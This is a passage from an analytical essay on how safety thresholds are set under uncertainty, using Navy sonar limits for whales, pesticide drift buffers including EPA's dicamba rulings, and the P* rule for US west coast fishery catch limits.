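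The US Navy uses curves but limits how far out they apply. *Criteria and Thresholds for U.S. Navy Acoustic and Explosive Effects Analysis* (Accomando, Finneran and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which counts responses with a probability of 50% or less only within 15 km for most toothed whales and 40 km for beaked whales. In the killer whale example, a 15 km limit would leave at most 707 whales in the count. The Marine Mammal Commission, a US government body, objected that an earlier set of limits contradicted the data behind the curves. The Navy's reason for the limits is that a whale mostly learns from a faint sound that something is there, so its reaction depends on what it is doing and how close the source is. The reactions of blue whales off California, for example, depended more on whether they were feeding than on how loud the sonar was.

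### Beaked whales

Military sonar has been linked to dozens of fatal beaked whale strandings since the 1960s, according to *Changes in the acoustic activity of beaked whales and sperm whales*. In one of the best-studied cases, 15 beaked whales and two minke whales stranded in the Bahamas in 2000 while five ships were using sonar in a nearby channel.

The injury criteria could not explain the strandings, because they implied that sonar was dangerous only within tens of metres of a ship, and the stranded whales had almost certainly not been that close. The whales' hearing could not explain them either, because it is best at frequencies well above those of the sonar. The leading explanation is that the whales' own reaction to the sonar harms them. *Navigating the unknown*, a review of threats to beaked whales, describes gas bubbles in the tissues of stranded animals, similar to those in divers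 with decompression sickness, that probably formed because the whales had changed how they dived. Flight is mostly a proxy for harm in birds, but it may be what kills a beaked whale. The disturbance limit therefore matters more for these whales than the injury limit.

The first experiments involved very few whales. *Beaked Whales Respond to Simulated and Actual Navy Sonar* (Tyack, Zimmer and colleagues, 2011) describes work at a Navy test range in the Bahamas, where seabed microphones pick up the clicks that Blainville's beaked whales make while hunting. The researchers attached recording tags to whales and played sounds to two of them, raising the volume until the whale reacted. One whale stopped clicking when simulated sonar reached 138 dB, then rose slowly and moved away. A few hours later it reacted to killer whale calls at only 98 dB, although the earlier sonar may have made it more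 sensitive. The other whale stopped clicking after noise that reached 142 dB.

During two real naval exercises, the microphones detected just over one group of hunting whales per hour, down from about four before. The groups they still detected were on average 16 km from the sonar, and the rest took two to three days to come back. A few groups kept hunting above 140 dB, so there was no sharp threshold. Still, US risk assessments at the time assumed that disturbance near 140 dB was very unlikely. Regulators already had a separate 120 dB limit for harbour porpoises, and Tyack and colleagues likewise proposed a limit of about 140 dB for beaked whales.

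The Navy's curve at the time had its 50% point at about 165 dB and was based on other species (killer whales, captive bottlenose dolphins and right whales). Moretti, Thomas and colleagues (2014) recount in *A Risk Function for Behavioral Disruption of Blainville’s Beaked Whales* that the Navy replaced it with a 140 dB cut-off in 2012. Allowing for absorption, sound from a 235 dB naval sonar falls to 165 dB about 3 km away and to 140 dB about 30 km away, so the 25 dB error in the borrowed threshold made the distance too short by a factor of ten.

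Moretti and colleagues then built a curve for the species itself. They compared how often groups began hunting dives near each microphone before and during a three-day exercise, and estimated that the chance of disturbance reaches 50% at 150 dB, with a 95% interval of 144 to 155 dB. This suggests that 140 dB was somewhat cautious as a median, although the curve still gives about a 20% chance of disturbance at 130 dB. The whales they studied live on a naval range and have probably heard a lot of sonar.

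Other beaked whales reacted at much lower levels. In *First direct measurements of behavioural responses by Cuvier's beaked whales*, DeRuiter, Southall and colleagues (2013) played simulated sonar to two Cuvier's beaked whales, a species that makes up 69% of recorded strandings linked to this type of sonar. One fled at 98 dB and the other at 127 dB, and neither made another deep dive for more than six hours. But one of them showed no such reaction to a real exercise about 118 km away, which it heard at 78 to 106 dB. Distance itself seemed to matter, perhaps because whales in an area with frequent exercises learn that faraway sonar is harmless.

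Wensveen, Isojunno and colleagues (2019), in *Northern bottlenose whales in a pristine environment respond strongly*, tested this idea near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen, where sonar is rare. In three experiments with 12 tagged whales, avoidance began at estimated levels of 117 to 126 dB and at distances from 0.8 to 28 km. Received level predicted the response better than distance did. Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, and several of the whales may have been travelling together. If the explanation is right, a limit measured on whales used to sonar would, because of distribution shift, be too lax for whales that have never heard it.

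The Navy now has a separate curve for beaked whales and harbour porpoises, which it groups as sensitive species. Accomando and colleagues put its 50% point at 133 dB, compared with 168 dB for other toothed whales and 185 dB for baleen whales. With spreading alone, sound from the 220 dB source falls to those levels at about 22 km, 400 m and 56 m. A limit based on pooled data for all whales could protect 95% of the animals in an area but none of the beaked whales, if they made up less than 5% of the total. More data on common species would make such a limit more precise without revealing this problem.

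The pooling may still hide other sensitive species. Killer whales belong to the group with the 168 dB midpoint, but the curve for killer whales alone has its midpoint at 141 dB, a difference of 27 dB, or a factor of 22 in distance. Eight experiments are a weak basis for a separate limit, but they are a reason not to assume that the group's average fits killer whales.

### Boats and the southern resident killer whales

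The southern residents are an endangered population of killer whales that feed in waters around Washington State. KLCC's *Transient killer whales are showing up more often in Washington waters* (2026) notes that underwater noise disrupts their feeding. Tyack and Thomas use them to show why the risk tolerance has to depend on the purpose of the limit. In Norway, whale-watching companies complained that naval exercises drove killer whales away, and a limit that kept half the whales in the area might have been enough for their business. Regulators are unlikely to accept a limit at which half the animals respond when the population is endangered.

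Since 2025, Washington has required boats to stay 1,000 yards (914 m) from these whales, up from 300 yards at the whales' sides under a 2019 state law. By the spreading formula, the change lowers the noise that reaches the whales from a given boat by about 10 dB. To stay within the federal 120 dB criterion for continuous noise, a boat can have a source level of up to about 169 dB at 300 yards and about 179 dB at 1,000 yards.

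A fixed distance only loosely controls how much noise a whale receives. A boat that is 10 dB louder cancels nearly all of the gain, and so do ten equally loud boats in place of one, because their sound energy adds up. A limit on the noise level at the whale would account for both, but a skipper has no way of knowing what a whale hears and can judge distance from the deck. The whales are also spending less time in these waters as their food dwindles, according to PBS News' *Using a drone and a poop-sniffing dog, scientists perform health checks* (2026). A whale that finds fewer fish presumably loses more when a boat disrupts a hunt, so a distance that was adequate when food was plentiful may no longer be enough.

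## Pesticide buffers and the dicamba failure

Washington's 1,000-yard distance stands in for a limit on noise. Pesticide regulators also set fixed distances, unsprayed strips called no-spray buffers, but they calculate them from a toxicity test and a measured curve of how dose changes with distance. The calculation works reasonably well for droplets that blow off a field during spraying. US regulators also relied on it for the weedkiller dicamba, which keeps evaporating for days after spraying, and ten years of crop damage, lawsuits and rewritten labels followed.

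### From spray rate to buffer width

The regulator estimates how much spray lands at a given distance from the field, compares it with a toxic level and requires the result, the hazard quotient, to stay below a trigger value:

hazard quotient = (application rate × drift fraction × correction factor) / (vegetation factor × toxic level)

The European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on risk mitigation measures on cypermethrin* (2019) applies the method to an insecticide. Farmers spray cereals with 25 g of cypermethrin per hectare, and 2.77% of that lands 1 m from the edge of the crop. The most sensitive species tested is a predatory mite, half of which die at 0.0029 g per hectare in a laboratory test. The calculation multiplies exposure by a correction factor of 10, in case other species are more sensitive than those tested. It also divides by a vegetation factor, 10 in these figures, because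 spray spreads over leaves at many heights rather than over a flat surface. These two factors cancel, so the result is 25 × 0.0277 / 0.0029, or 239, compared with a trigger of 2.

| Distance from the crop | Hazard quotient, cereals | Hazard quotient, potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 239 | 478 |
| 10 m | 25 | 50 |
| 20 m | 13 | 26 |
| 50 m | 5.2 | 10 |
| 100 m | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 150 m | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 250 m | 1.0 | 2.1 |

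Cereals need a buffer of 133 m, and potatoes, which get twice the dose, would need 270 m. The other standard test species, a small parasitic wasp, tolerates nearly 300 times as much cypermethrin as the mite. If the buffers were based on the wasp's tolerance, neither crop would need one.

The drift fraction comes from a curve fitted to field trials, in which the percentage of spray that lands at x metres is 2.7705 × x^(−0.9787). Doubling the distance therefore roughly halves the dose, as it does for sound pressure in open water. The curve follows the 90th percentile of measured drift rather than the average, so it already includes some margin for unusually high drift. The two factors of ten cancel, so a trigger quotient of 2 means that regulators accept twice the dose that kills half the mites in the laboratory, because they reason that laboratory tests overstate the effect outdoors.

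The largest uncertainty in the calculation is how much the laboratory tests overstate the risk. The lowest rate tested in field studies was 0.2 g per hectare, about 70 times the laboratory figure, and it had slight and temporary effects on some species. EFSA calculates that staying below that rate would take a buffer of at least 2 m for cereals, so it can conclude only that the right buffer is between 2 and 133 m. A field trial at lower doses could narrow that range, but better drift measurements would do little to narrow it.

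European guidance also lets assessors assume that drift measures cut drift by at most 95%, which a buffer of about 21 m achieves on its own. Wind changes during spraying and the sprayer's boom bounces over rough ground, so the much larger reductions that cypermethrin needs may not happen in the field. The cap is a crude but sensible allowance for model error.

A farmer can also reduce drift at its source by using nozzles that make larger droplets. Cutting drift by 50% shrinks the cereal buffer from 133 to 66 m, cutting it by 75% shrinks the buffer to 33 m, and cutting it by 90% shrinks it to 13 m. On a curve like this one, halving the drift protects about as well as doubling the buffer's width, and it leaves far more of the field usable.

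### Dicamba from 2016 to 2026

Dicamba kills broadleaf plants by imitating one of their growth hormones. Soybean farmers used to spray it only before planting or around harvest, because it would have killed a growing crop. Monsanto engineered soybeans and cotton to tolerate it so that farmers could spray "over the top" of the growing plants and kill the weeds between them, but ordinary soybeans in neighboring fields were still vulnerable.

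The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew that dicamba evaporates. When it first approved over-the-top spraying in November 2016, it chose a formulation with "less potential to volatilize and move off the target area" (EPA, *Dicamba XtendiMax Conditional Registration*, 2016). The labels required a downwind buffer of 110 feet (34 m), or 220 feet at a higher spray rate (*Downwind buffers and susceptible crop restrictions for new dicamba products*). Farm Progress (2016) reported that the agency did not expect any off-site incidents.

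The Center for Food Safety's *EPA Reapproves Dangerous, Drift-Prone Pesticide Dicamba* (2026) cites a US Department of Agriculture estimate that drift damaged up to 15 million acres of soybeans in 2018, which would be about 18% of an average year's soybean harvest. The figure is an upper limit quoted by an opponent of dicamba, but EPA doesn't deny that the harm was serious. Its 2026 decision memorandum, attached to the National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026), describes damage to orchards, gardens and trees as well as crops, and conflicts between neighbours, including a fatal shooting.

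In 2018 EPA renewed the approvals with the same 110-foot buffer. In counties with endangered species, it added a 57-foot strip around the other sides of the field. In June 2020 a federal appeals court struck down the approvals for three of the four products then on the market because EPA had understated some risks and ignored others. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026), the court also faulted the agency for refusing to estimate how much damage dicamba had done.

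EPA approved dicamba again four months later. Its *Memorandum Supporting Decision to Approve Registration for the Uses of Dicamba* (2020) more than doubled the downwind buffer, to 240 feet (73 m). Where endangered species lived, EPA required 310 feet downwind and kept the 57-foot strip. The new labels also required an additive to reduce evaporation and set calendar cutoff dates for spraying.

Damage continued, although reports of it fell between 2022 and 2024. The 2026 memorandum gives several reasons why reports might have fallen without any reduction in drift. Some farmers bought dicamba-tolerant seed only to protect their crops from their neighbours' drift. Others stopped reporting because nothing came of it or because they didn't want a quarrel. In Illinois, farm complaints to the state have declined since 2019, but a conservation group that surveys the same region every year says that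 damage to trees and other plants outside farmland has stayed high.

In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona struck down the approvals a second time because EPA hadn't given the public notice and a chance to comment, so the ruling isn't evidence of whether 240 feet was enough. On 6 February 2026, after a comment period that drew more than 70,000 responses, EPA approved three products in 34 states for two growing seasons, again with a 240-foot buffer.

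### A buffer for droplets only

EPA calculated the 240-foot buffer from spray drift, as the distance at which the dose falls to a level that causes 10% visible injury in ordinary plants. Visible injury is a cautious proxy for lost growth. When a dose reduced a plant's height by 5%, visible injury exceeded 10% in 95% of observed cases, so a plant with less than 10% visible injury has probably lost little growth. The proxy is less cautious for a nursery that sells ornamental trees, because curled leaves are themselves a loss there.

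The width also depends heavily on what counts as harm. For endangered species, the same assessment found that drift could affect individual plants out to 310 feet but whole populations only out to 15 feet.

None of these distances accounts for vapour. The memorandum predicts that plants will be exposed to it "both near the field and across wide landscape areas". *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (Bauer, 2026) reports damage much farther away than any buffer extends, and even one mile is 22 times 240 feet.

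The buffer also protects only the downwind side of the field. Suppose a farmer sprays on Monday in a west wind and leaves the eastern strip unsprayed. On Tuesday the wind turns and carries vapour onto the neighbour's field to the west, where there is no buffer. The label forbids spraying while the wind blows towards sensitive crops in an adjacent field, but that rule also applies only during spraying.

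A rough calculation shows that widening the buffer has a limited effect here. If dicamba droplets followed the European drift curve, going from 110 to 240 feet would cut the droplet dose at the field edge by about 53%. But if droplets and vapour contributed equally to the dose at 110 feet, and vapour were about as concentrated at 240 feet, the total dose would fall by only 27%. Even a buffer that stopped every droplet would leave half the original dose. Spraying half as much dicamba would halve the dose from both droplets and vapour.

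Wider buffers also reduce yield because farmers lose control of weeds inside them, as EPA (2025) notes in an assessment of dicamba's benefits. On a square 40-acre field, 1,320 feet on each side, a 240-foot strip along one edge takes up 18% of the land. The same strip along all four edges would take up 60% and still be far too narrow to contain dicamba that travels a mile.

EPA names spray drift and evaporation as the main causes of the damage but says it can't work out how much each contributed. Some farmers ignored the buffer, left out the additive or failed to clean their tanks, and some of the dicamba came from cornfields and pastures, where other rules apply. The best evidence that evaporation mattered comes from states that restricted spraying in warm weather. In three states with data, reported incidents fell by 50 to 70% after an earlier cut-off date for spraying. In Minnesota, which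 combined an earlier date with a ban above 85°F (29°C), they fell by a further 95%. This points to evaporation because heat affects it much more than it affects where droplets land. These figures also rest on complaints, and an earlier cut-off reduces spraying overall, particularly after a wet spring. But the drop in Minnesota was so large that heat probably mattered a good deal.

EPA's error in 2016 was in its model. The agency assumed the new formulation had dealt with evaporation, so it calculated the buffer for droplets alone.

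### Acting on the source

Most of the other conditions on the 2026 label reduce how much dicamba leaves the field, so they protect neighbours on every side and at any distance, which a buffer can't do for vapour.

Dicamba evaporates more readily from an acidic spray mixture, so farmers must add a product that keeps acidity down. EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* says the required amount has doubled from 20 to 40 ounces per acre. The label also bans mixing dicamba with ammonium sulphate, a common additive that increases evaporation. EPA expects these requirements to make dicamba more expensive to use than its main rival, 2,4-D.

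Nobody may spray dicamba if the forecast high for that day or the next is 95°F (35°C) or above. If the forecast high is between 85 and 95°F, a farmer may treat at most half of their dicamba-tolerant acres in the county and has to wait until the third day to treat the rest. These limits don't apply below 85°F.

EPA has also halved the annual limit, from 2 pounds of dicamba per acre to 1, but this mainly removes spraying earlier in the season, when evaporation is less of a problem. *Dicamba 2026* (2026), a University of Tennessee summary, notes that the 2020 label allowed four applications of half a pound, of which only two could be over the top. The new label allows two applications, and both can be over the top. A farmer who sprays twice in summer can therefore release as much dicamba in hot weather as before.

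The half-acreage rule has a similar weakness. EPA first proposed letting farmers treat at most 60% of any single field at temperatures between 85 and 95°F. Farmers objected that they would have to make several trips to each field and that fast-growing weeds would get out of control. The final rule instead applies to a farmer's total acreage in the county, so someone with two equal fields can spray all of one at 94°F. This spreads the release of vapour across the landscape over several days, but it doesn't benefit the family living beside the sprayed field.

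The required forecast also covers only two days, although EPA says dicamba can move through the air for several days after spraying. A farmer may legally spray on Monday if the forecast for Monday and Tuesday is mild, even if the forecast for Wednesday is 100°F.

Farmers can shorten the 240-foot buffer by using windbreaks, hooded sprayers and other equipment that reduces droplet drift. Each measure earns a percentage credit, and the label adds the credits, so two measures worth 50% each reduce the buffer to zero. This gives too much credit even for droplet drift. If each measure stops half the drift, a quarter still gets through, and if dose halves as distance doubles, the buffer should be about 60 feet. The cypermethrin assessment multiplies its reductions for this reason. A hood over the nozzles also does nothing about dicamba that evaporates from the leaves the next day.

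Restrictions on the spraying itself are harder to check than an unsprayed strip of ground. An inspector can measure the strip a week later, but must rely on receipts and records to know what was in the tank. EPA faced this problem with temperature inversions, in which a layer of warm air traps fine droplets near the ground and lets them drift in unpredictable directions. It had planned to let farmers judge whether an inversion was happening. Commenters replied that fixed hours were easier to follow and enforce, so the final label prohibits spraying during an inversion and also limits spraying to the period from one hour after sunrise to two hours before sunset.

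### The dispute over the 2026 label

EPA concedes that earlier dicamba use caused damage. It argues that the new label deals separately with droplets, vapour and runoff, and that the restrictions together are the strictest it has ever required for dicamba. It also argues that farmers need the product, because weeds such as Palmer amaranth have become resistant to other herbicides and can grow 3 inches a day. The approval expires in February 2028, and EPA says it can act sooner if the protections fail.

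The Center for Food Safety replies that EPA has kept drift buffers that had already failed and removed the only buffer meant for vapour, which protected endangered species. It adds that additives of this kind have failed before, and that EPA dropped a proposed cut-off date of 12 June for soybeans. Two of its other complaints don't match the final label, which still restricts the hours of spraying and requires the additive at every temperature. EPA's public summary, by contrast, overstates the restrictions by listing a ban on spraying within 48 hours before expected rain, which the decision memorandum had dropped.

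The critics' strongest point is about temperature. The Center for Biological Diversity obtained documents showing that in May 2025 EPA offered Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, a choice between a ban above 85°F and a looser rule that allowed spraying up to 95°F on a reduced area. Bayer chose the looser rule, and the final label closely resembles it. EPA says it allowed hot-weather spraying because southern farmers need to control weeds early in the season, when it is already warm there. That is a legitimate concern, and states can still add stricter limits. But Minnesota's 85°F limit had the best record of any measure in EPA's review, and the agency let a manufacturer with an obvious interest choose the weaker alternative.

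Both sides went to court within three weeks of the approval. The National Family Farm Coalition and three other groups sought to overturn it in the appeals court that had ruled in 2020. Four days later, the American Soybean Association (2026) asked a different appeals court to review the restrictions, which it calls arbitrary. In September, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026) announced another lawsuit, for records of how two former industry lobbyists at EPA handled the decision.

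Evidence from the first season is thin. In September 2026 the Center for Food Safety's science director said that observers in the Midwest had seen as much damage as ever, or more. He gave no acreage and didn't name the observers, so his statement justifies little more than looking for data. By 15 January 2027 the manufacturers must send EPA their first collected reports of damage, including cases where the farmer didn't follow the label. Where the manufacturers have the information, the reports must give the temperature at the time of spraying and the distance to the damaged plants, which could help show whether vapour or droplets caused the damage.

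## Catch limits in fisheries

EPA's 240-foot buffer did not allow for the possibility that the agency had misunderstood how dicamba travels. Fisheries managers on the US west coast do allow for that kind of mistake. They estimate the largest catch, in tonnes, that a stock of fish can sustain, and then permit somewhat less. They base the size of the cut on how much their scientists' estimates have changed over the years.

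Congress made annual catch limits compulsory in 2006, when it renewed the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law. For each stock, scientists run a stock assessment, a model that uses past catches, surveys and the ages of sampled fish to estimate how many fish are in the sea. They multiply the estimated stock by the harvest rate that should give the largest catch year after year. The result is the overfishing limit, which is T here because the law treats any larger catch as overfishing.

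### The P* rule

An assessment gives only an estimate of the overfishing limit. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) sets out how the council, which manages fishing off Washington, Oregon and California, gets from that estimate to a permitted catch. It assumes that the true limit follows a lognormal distribution around the estimate and applies the quantile rule:

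acceptable catch = estimated limit × exp(z × σ)

This is the formula from the server example, with P*, the accepted chance of overfishing, in place of α. For a P* of 0.40, z is −0.253, which gives the following for the three values of σ that the council first adopted:

| Type of stock | σ | z × σ | Acceptable catch, as a share of the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | 0.36 | −0.091 | 91% |
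| Data-moderate | 0.72 | −0.182 | 83% |
| Data-poor | 1.44 | −0.365 | 69% |

A committee of scientists decides σ, which is a technical question, and the council chooses P*, which is a value judgement. By law P* can't exceed 0.5, the value at which the buffer is zero. The council's own limit is 0.45.

### Measuring σ by disagreement

*A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) showed why it is a mistake to use each assessment's own margin of error as σ.

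The stated error in a stock estimate depends on how quickly the model's fit to the data worsens as the estimate moves away from its best value. It covers only estimation error and treats some poorly known quantities as exact, such as the share of fish that die of natural causes each year. Analysts with little data have to fix more of these quantities in advance, which makes the stated error smaller, so their estimate can look more certain even though they know less about the stock.

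Ralston and colleagues collected 81 assessments of 17 data-rich stocks and compared different estimates of the same stock's size in the same year. The analysts, reviewers, software, data and assumptions had often changed between assessments, so the spread of the estimates gives an idea of model error. They took the logarithm of each estimate, subtracted the average for that stock and year, and pooled the differences over the latest 20 years of each series. The standard deviation was 0.36, or about 37% of the stock's size. The errors stated in the assessments averaged 18%.

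A P* of 0.40 would cut the catch by about 4.5% using the stated error, but cuts it by 9% using the measured disagreement. Other ways of calculating the disagreement gave an average σ per stock from 0.31 to 0.38, which would change the cut by less than two percentage points.

Pacific whiting is one of the council's most valuable and best-studied stocks. Scientists assessed it 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of the spawning stock in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The spread was widest for that year, and whiting's σ over the whole period was 0.29, below the pooled figure. Still, even with plenty of data, a single assessment could have been wrong by a factor of several.

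Shortspine thornyhead, a long-lived deepwater rockfish, had a stated error of only 9%, tied for the smallest of the 17, but by far the largest disagreement, with a σ of 0.92. Much of this disagreement came from one assumption about how readily fishing gear catches the largest thornyheads. New information suggested that it catches them less readily than middle-sized ones, and the 2005 estimate changed greatly as a result. The stated error of a model that assumed otherwise would not have revealed this, however much data was added. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025), a 2023 assessment put the stock's overfishing limit much lower than before, and by 2025 its catch limit was 68% below the 2020 level.

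In four of the 17 stocks, though, including Pacific sardine, the stated error was larger than the disagreement between assessments. Many stocks had only three assessments, so some will agree by chance, which is a good reason to pool the results as Ralston and colleagues did.

They call their σ a lower bound because it covers only uncertainty about the present size of the stock. The overfishing limit also depends on a forecast and on the right harvest rate, and they treated the harvest rate as known. σ also leaves out changes in climate and in the rest of the ecosystem. They acknowledge that repeated assessments aren't independent, because the assessments use much of the same data. If every assessment of a stock shares a mistake, their estimates will be close together and σ will be small.

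The values for less-studied stocks have a weaker basis. The scientific committee agreed that uncertainty can't be lower where data are scarcer, so it doubled 0.36 for data-moderate stocks and quadrupled it for data-poor ones. Nobody measured these factors, which matter a good deal because fewer than 30% of the roughly 90 species in the council's groundfish plan had ever been assessed.

### Projected limits and ageing assessments

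Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, covered part of what the first σ left out. They took 18 assessments of seven stocks, projected each one forward a year from every starting year between 1994 and 2008, and compared the resulting overfishing limits. Comparing the limits captures disagreement about how productive the stock is and which ages of fish the boats catch, as well as how many fish there are.

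The σ for the limits was 0.45 when the projections included random variation in the number of young fish, and 0.56 when they didn't. The older method, applied to the same 18 assessments, gave 0.29. So scientists disagreed considerably more about the limits, which are what managers use, than about the size of the stock.

The pooled figure combines stocks with very different values of σ, such as 0.82 for canary rockfish and 0.12 for petrale sole. At a P* of 0.45, those values would cut the catch by about 10% and 1.5%, respectively. But the canary figure comes from just two assessments, and setting a separate buffer for each stock on so little evidence would mostly give smaller buffers to stocks whose assessments happened to agree.

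The council's scientists revised σ in 2019. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) explains that they scaled the new estimate up because the seven stocks had shown less disagreement than the full set. They set σ at 0.5 for data-rich stocks, then doubled and quadrupled it to get 1.0 and 2.0 for the others.

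They also made σ grow with the age of the assessment for all but the data-poor stocks:

σ after t years = baseline σ × (1 + 0.075 × (t − 1))

If a stock is smaller than its assessment suggests and boats take the full permitted catch, the gap between the real and estimated stock widens every year. After ten years, the σ of a data-rich stock is 0.84, and the cut at a P* of 0.45 has risen from 6.1% to 10.0%. The count of years restarts with each new assessment. An old estimate therefore reduces the fleet's permitted catch, which gives the industry a reason to want new data. Council and federal staff have not yet found another US council with a formal rule of this kind.

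The fishing industry has mainly seen the drawbacks of the safety margin. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), from the panel that advises on behalf of the fishery, objected to a new formula under which σ would grow faster for species with high natural mortality. It called this a "behind-the-scenes change" at a time when trust in assessments was at an all-time low. This complaint about procedure is fair, because a formula that scientists can adjust between seasons looks arbitrary to the people whose catch depends on it, even if each adjustment is sound.

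Changes in the estimated limit are still much larger than the buffer. Between 2025 and the default figures for 2027, the overfishing limits for sablefish, English sole and widow rockfish each fell by 60 to 64%, while their 2025 buffers were between 6 and 21%. Some of the fall may be a real decline in the fish, but if even a third of it corrects an earlier overestimate, the buffers for sablefish and widow rockfish were too small to cover that error.

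### What a wider buffer costs

The textbook model of a fish population, in which growth slows as the stock fills its habitat, shows roughly how the width of the buffer affects the stock and the catch. Suppose boats fish at f times the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The stock then settles at 2 − f times the size that produces that yield, and the annual catch settles at f × (2 − f) times the maximum. If f reaches 2, the stock disappears.

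Now suppose the assessment is off by a random factor with a σ of 0.5 and nobody ever corrects it. The fishing rate f is then the buffered share of the limit multiplied by that factor. Averaging over many such stocks gives:

| P* | Cut in catch | Typical stock (1 = size giving maximum yield) | Average long-run yield, as a share of the maximum | Stocks fished out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 1.00 | 77% | 8% |
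| 0.45 | 6% | 1.06 | 79% | 7% |
| 0.40 | 12% | 1.12 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 23% | 1.23 | 81% | 3% |
| 0.20 | 34% | 1.34 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 1.56 | 68% | 0.1% |

Lowering P* from 0.45 to 0.20 barely reduces long-run yield, because catches from stocks that would otherwise have collapsed offset the smaller catches from healthy ones. The chance of losing the stock altogether falls from 7% to 1%. Average yield drops noticeably only when P* is much lower.

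The assumption that nobody corrects the error is pessimistic. Regular assessments would catch many of the worst mistakes before the stock disappeared, which would weaken the case for a wide buffer. The table also leaves out the effects of the transition. A fleet that moves from a P* of 0.45 to 0.20 loses about 30% of its permitted catch in the first year, while the benefit comes later and may go to other people.

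### Northern cod

In the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, the error went uncorrected for years. After Canada extended its fishing waters to 200 miles in 1977, it adopted a target that was cautious for its time. The fleet was to catch about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, less than the rate that would have yielded the most fish from each generation.

Catching a fifth of the stock is safe only if the estimate of the stock is right. In the 1980s the assessments relied heavily on commercial trawlers' catch rates to estimate how many cod there were. Those rates stayed high while the stock shrank, because cod gathered in dense schools and crews became better at finding them. Inshore fishermen, who had to wait for the fish to come to them, complained that their catches were falling.

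In 1989 government scientists revised their estimate sharply downwards and concluded that the fleet had been fishing at more than double the target rate. Meeting the target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but ministers, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. They closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and Canada did not lift the moratorium until 2024. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse, but fishing at twice the target rate left the stock little capacity to withstand the cold.

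The P* rule in its present form would not have saved the cod. With a σ of 0.5 and a P* of 0.45, it would have reduced the quota by 6%. If assessments of a stock typically come out at twice its true size, the real chance of overfishing under that rule is about 90%. Offsetting a twofold error requires a buffer that halves the catch, which corresponds to a P* of about 8%. σ might also have looked misleadingly small, because successive assessments based on the same trawlers could have agreed with one another. The inshore catches, a different kind of evidence, provided the useful warning.

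Sources disagree about whether stock estimates still tend to be too high. *Fisheries research overestimates global fish stocks, say experts*, a 2024 press release, reports that even the catch limits scientists recommended were often too high, citing North Sea sole, whose assessments repeatedly showed "phantom recoveries". *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments* (2022) compared repeated assessments of many stocks and, according to the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*, found little evidence of bias between them. Both findings could be correct, because assessments can be consistent with each other and share an error, and estimates that are unbiased on average can still be biased for a particular stock.

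The P* rule is far more sensitive to bias than to an error in σ. Suppose managers use a σ of 0.36 and a P* of 0.40. If the true σ is 0.5, the chance of overfishing rises only from 40% to 43%. If instead the estimates are typically 25% too high, it rises to 64%. Managers could introduce such a bias unintentionally, for instance by having assessments rechecked only when they lower the limit.

### Is a 45% chance of overfishing defensible?

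A 45% chance of harm would be far too high for the server, and is much higher than the 5 or 10% that bird managers use. Rules for marine mammals look stricter. Ralston and colleagues note that the International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales sets the catch close to the 40th percentile of the distribution of possible limits. The US limit on how many marine mammals people may kill, mostly by accident in fishing gear, is calculated from the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate. At a σ of 0.5, the 45th, 40th and 20th percentiles are 94%, 88% and 66% of the median.

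The percentiles understate how much more cautious the mammal rules are, because both rules contain other safeguards. The whaling procedure allows no catch from a stock estimated to be below 54% of its original size. The US rule multiplies its low population estimate by half the species' maximum growth rate and by a recovery factor that can be as low as 0.1 for an endangered species. At 0.1, that factor alone cuts the limit by more than any percentile in the fisheries table.

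Fish stocks have protection beyond the uncertainty buffer. In 2011 the buffer left data-rich stocks with 96% of their overfishing limit, but catch limits were set at 17% of the overfishing limit for canary rockfish and 12% for widow rockfish because both were recovering from earlier overfishing. Since 2017, about 40% of the council's stocks have also had catches below a quarter of their limits, partly because a low limit on one species can keep boats away from others that swim with it. Between 2011 and 2024, catches exceeded a limit only six times. For most of these stocks, the real chance of overfishing is therefore far below 45%.

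This defence fails for the fish that people most want to catch. Catches of petrale sole and of sablefish north of central California exceeded 90% of the limit in eight of those 14 years. For these stocks, the buffer has to provide nearly all the protection against an overestimate.

The cost formula from the first section offers another way to judge P*. A P* of 0.45 is right if a tonne of overfishing is 1.2 times as bad as a tonne of unused catch. A P* of 0.40 implies a ratio of 1.5, and 0.20 a ratio of 4. For a small excess in a single year, a ratio near 1 is plausible, since the stock can grow back. But most uncaught fish are still there the next year, and some will have bred, so later catches can make up part of the loss from caution. The best argument for a high P* is that the fleet can't recover the income it loses this year.

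P* also doesn't reflect how large the excess is. With a σ of 0.5 and a P* of 0.45, there is a 17% chance that the permitted catch is more than one and a half times the true limit, and a 7% chance that it is more than double. An estimate that is too high also stays in use until the next assessment, so overfishing tends to continue for several years, long enough to do lasting damage. A P* of 0.45 seems defensible for a lightly fished stock that is assessed often. For a heavily fished stock with an old assessment, a P* nearer 0.20 would be easier to justify, and the rough model above suggests that it need not reduce long-run yield by much.

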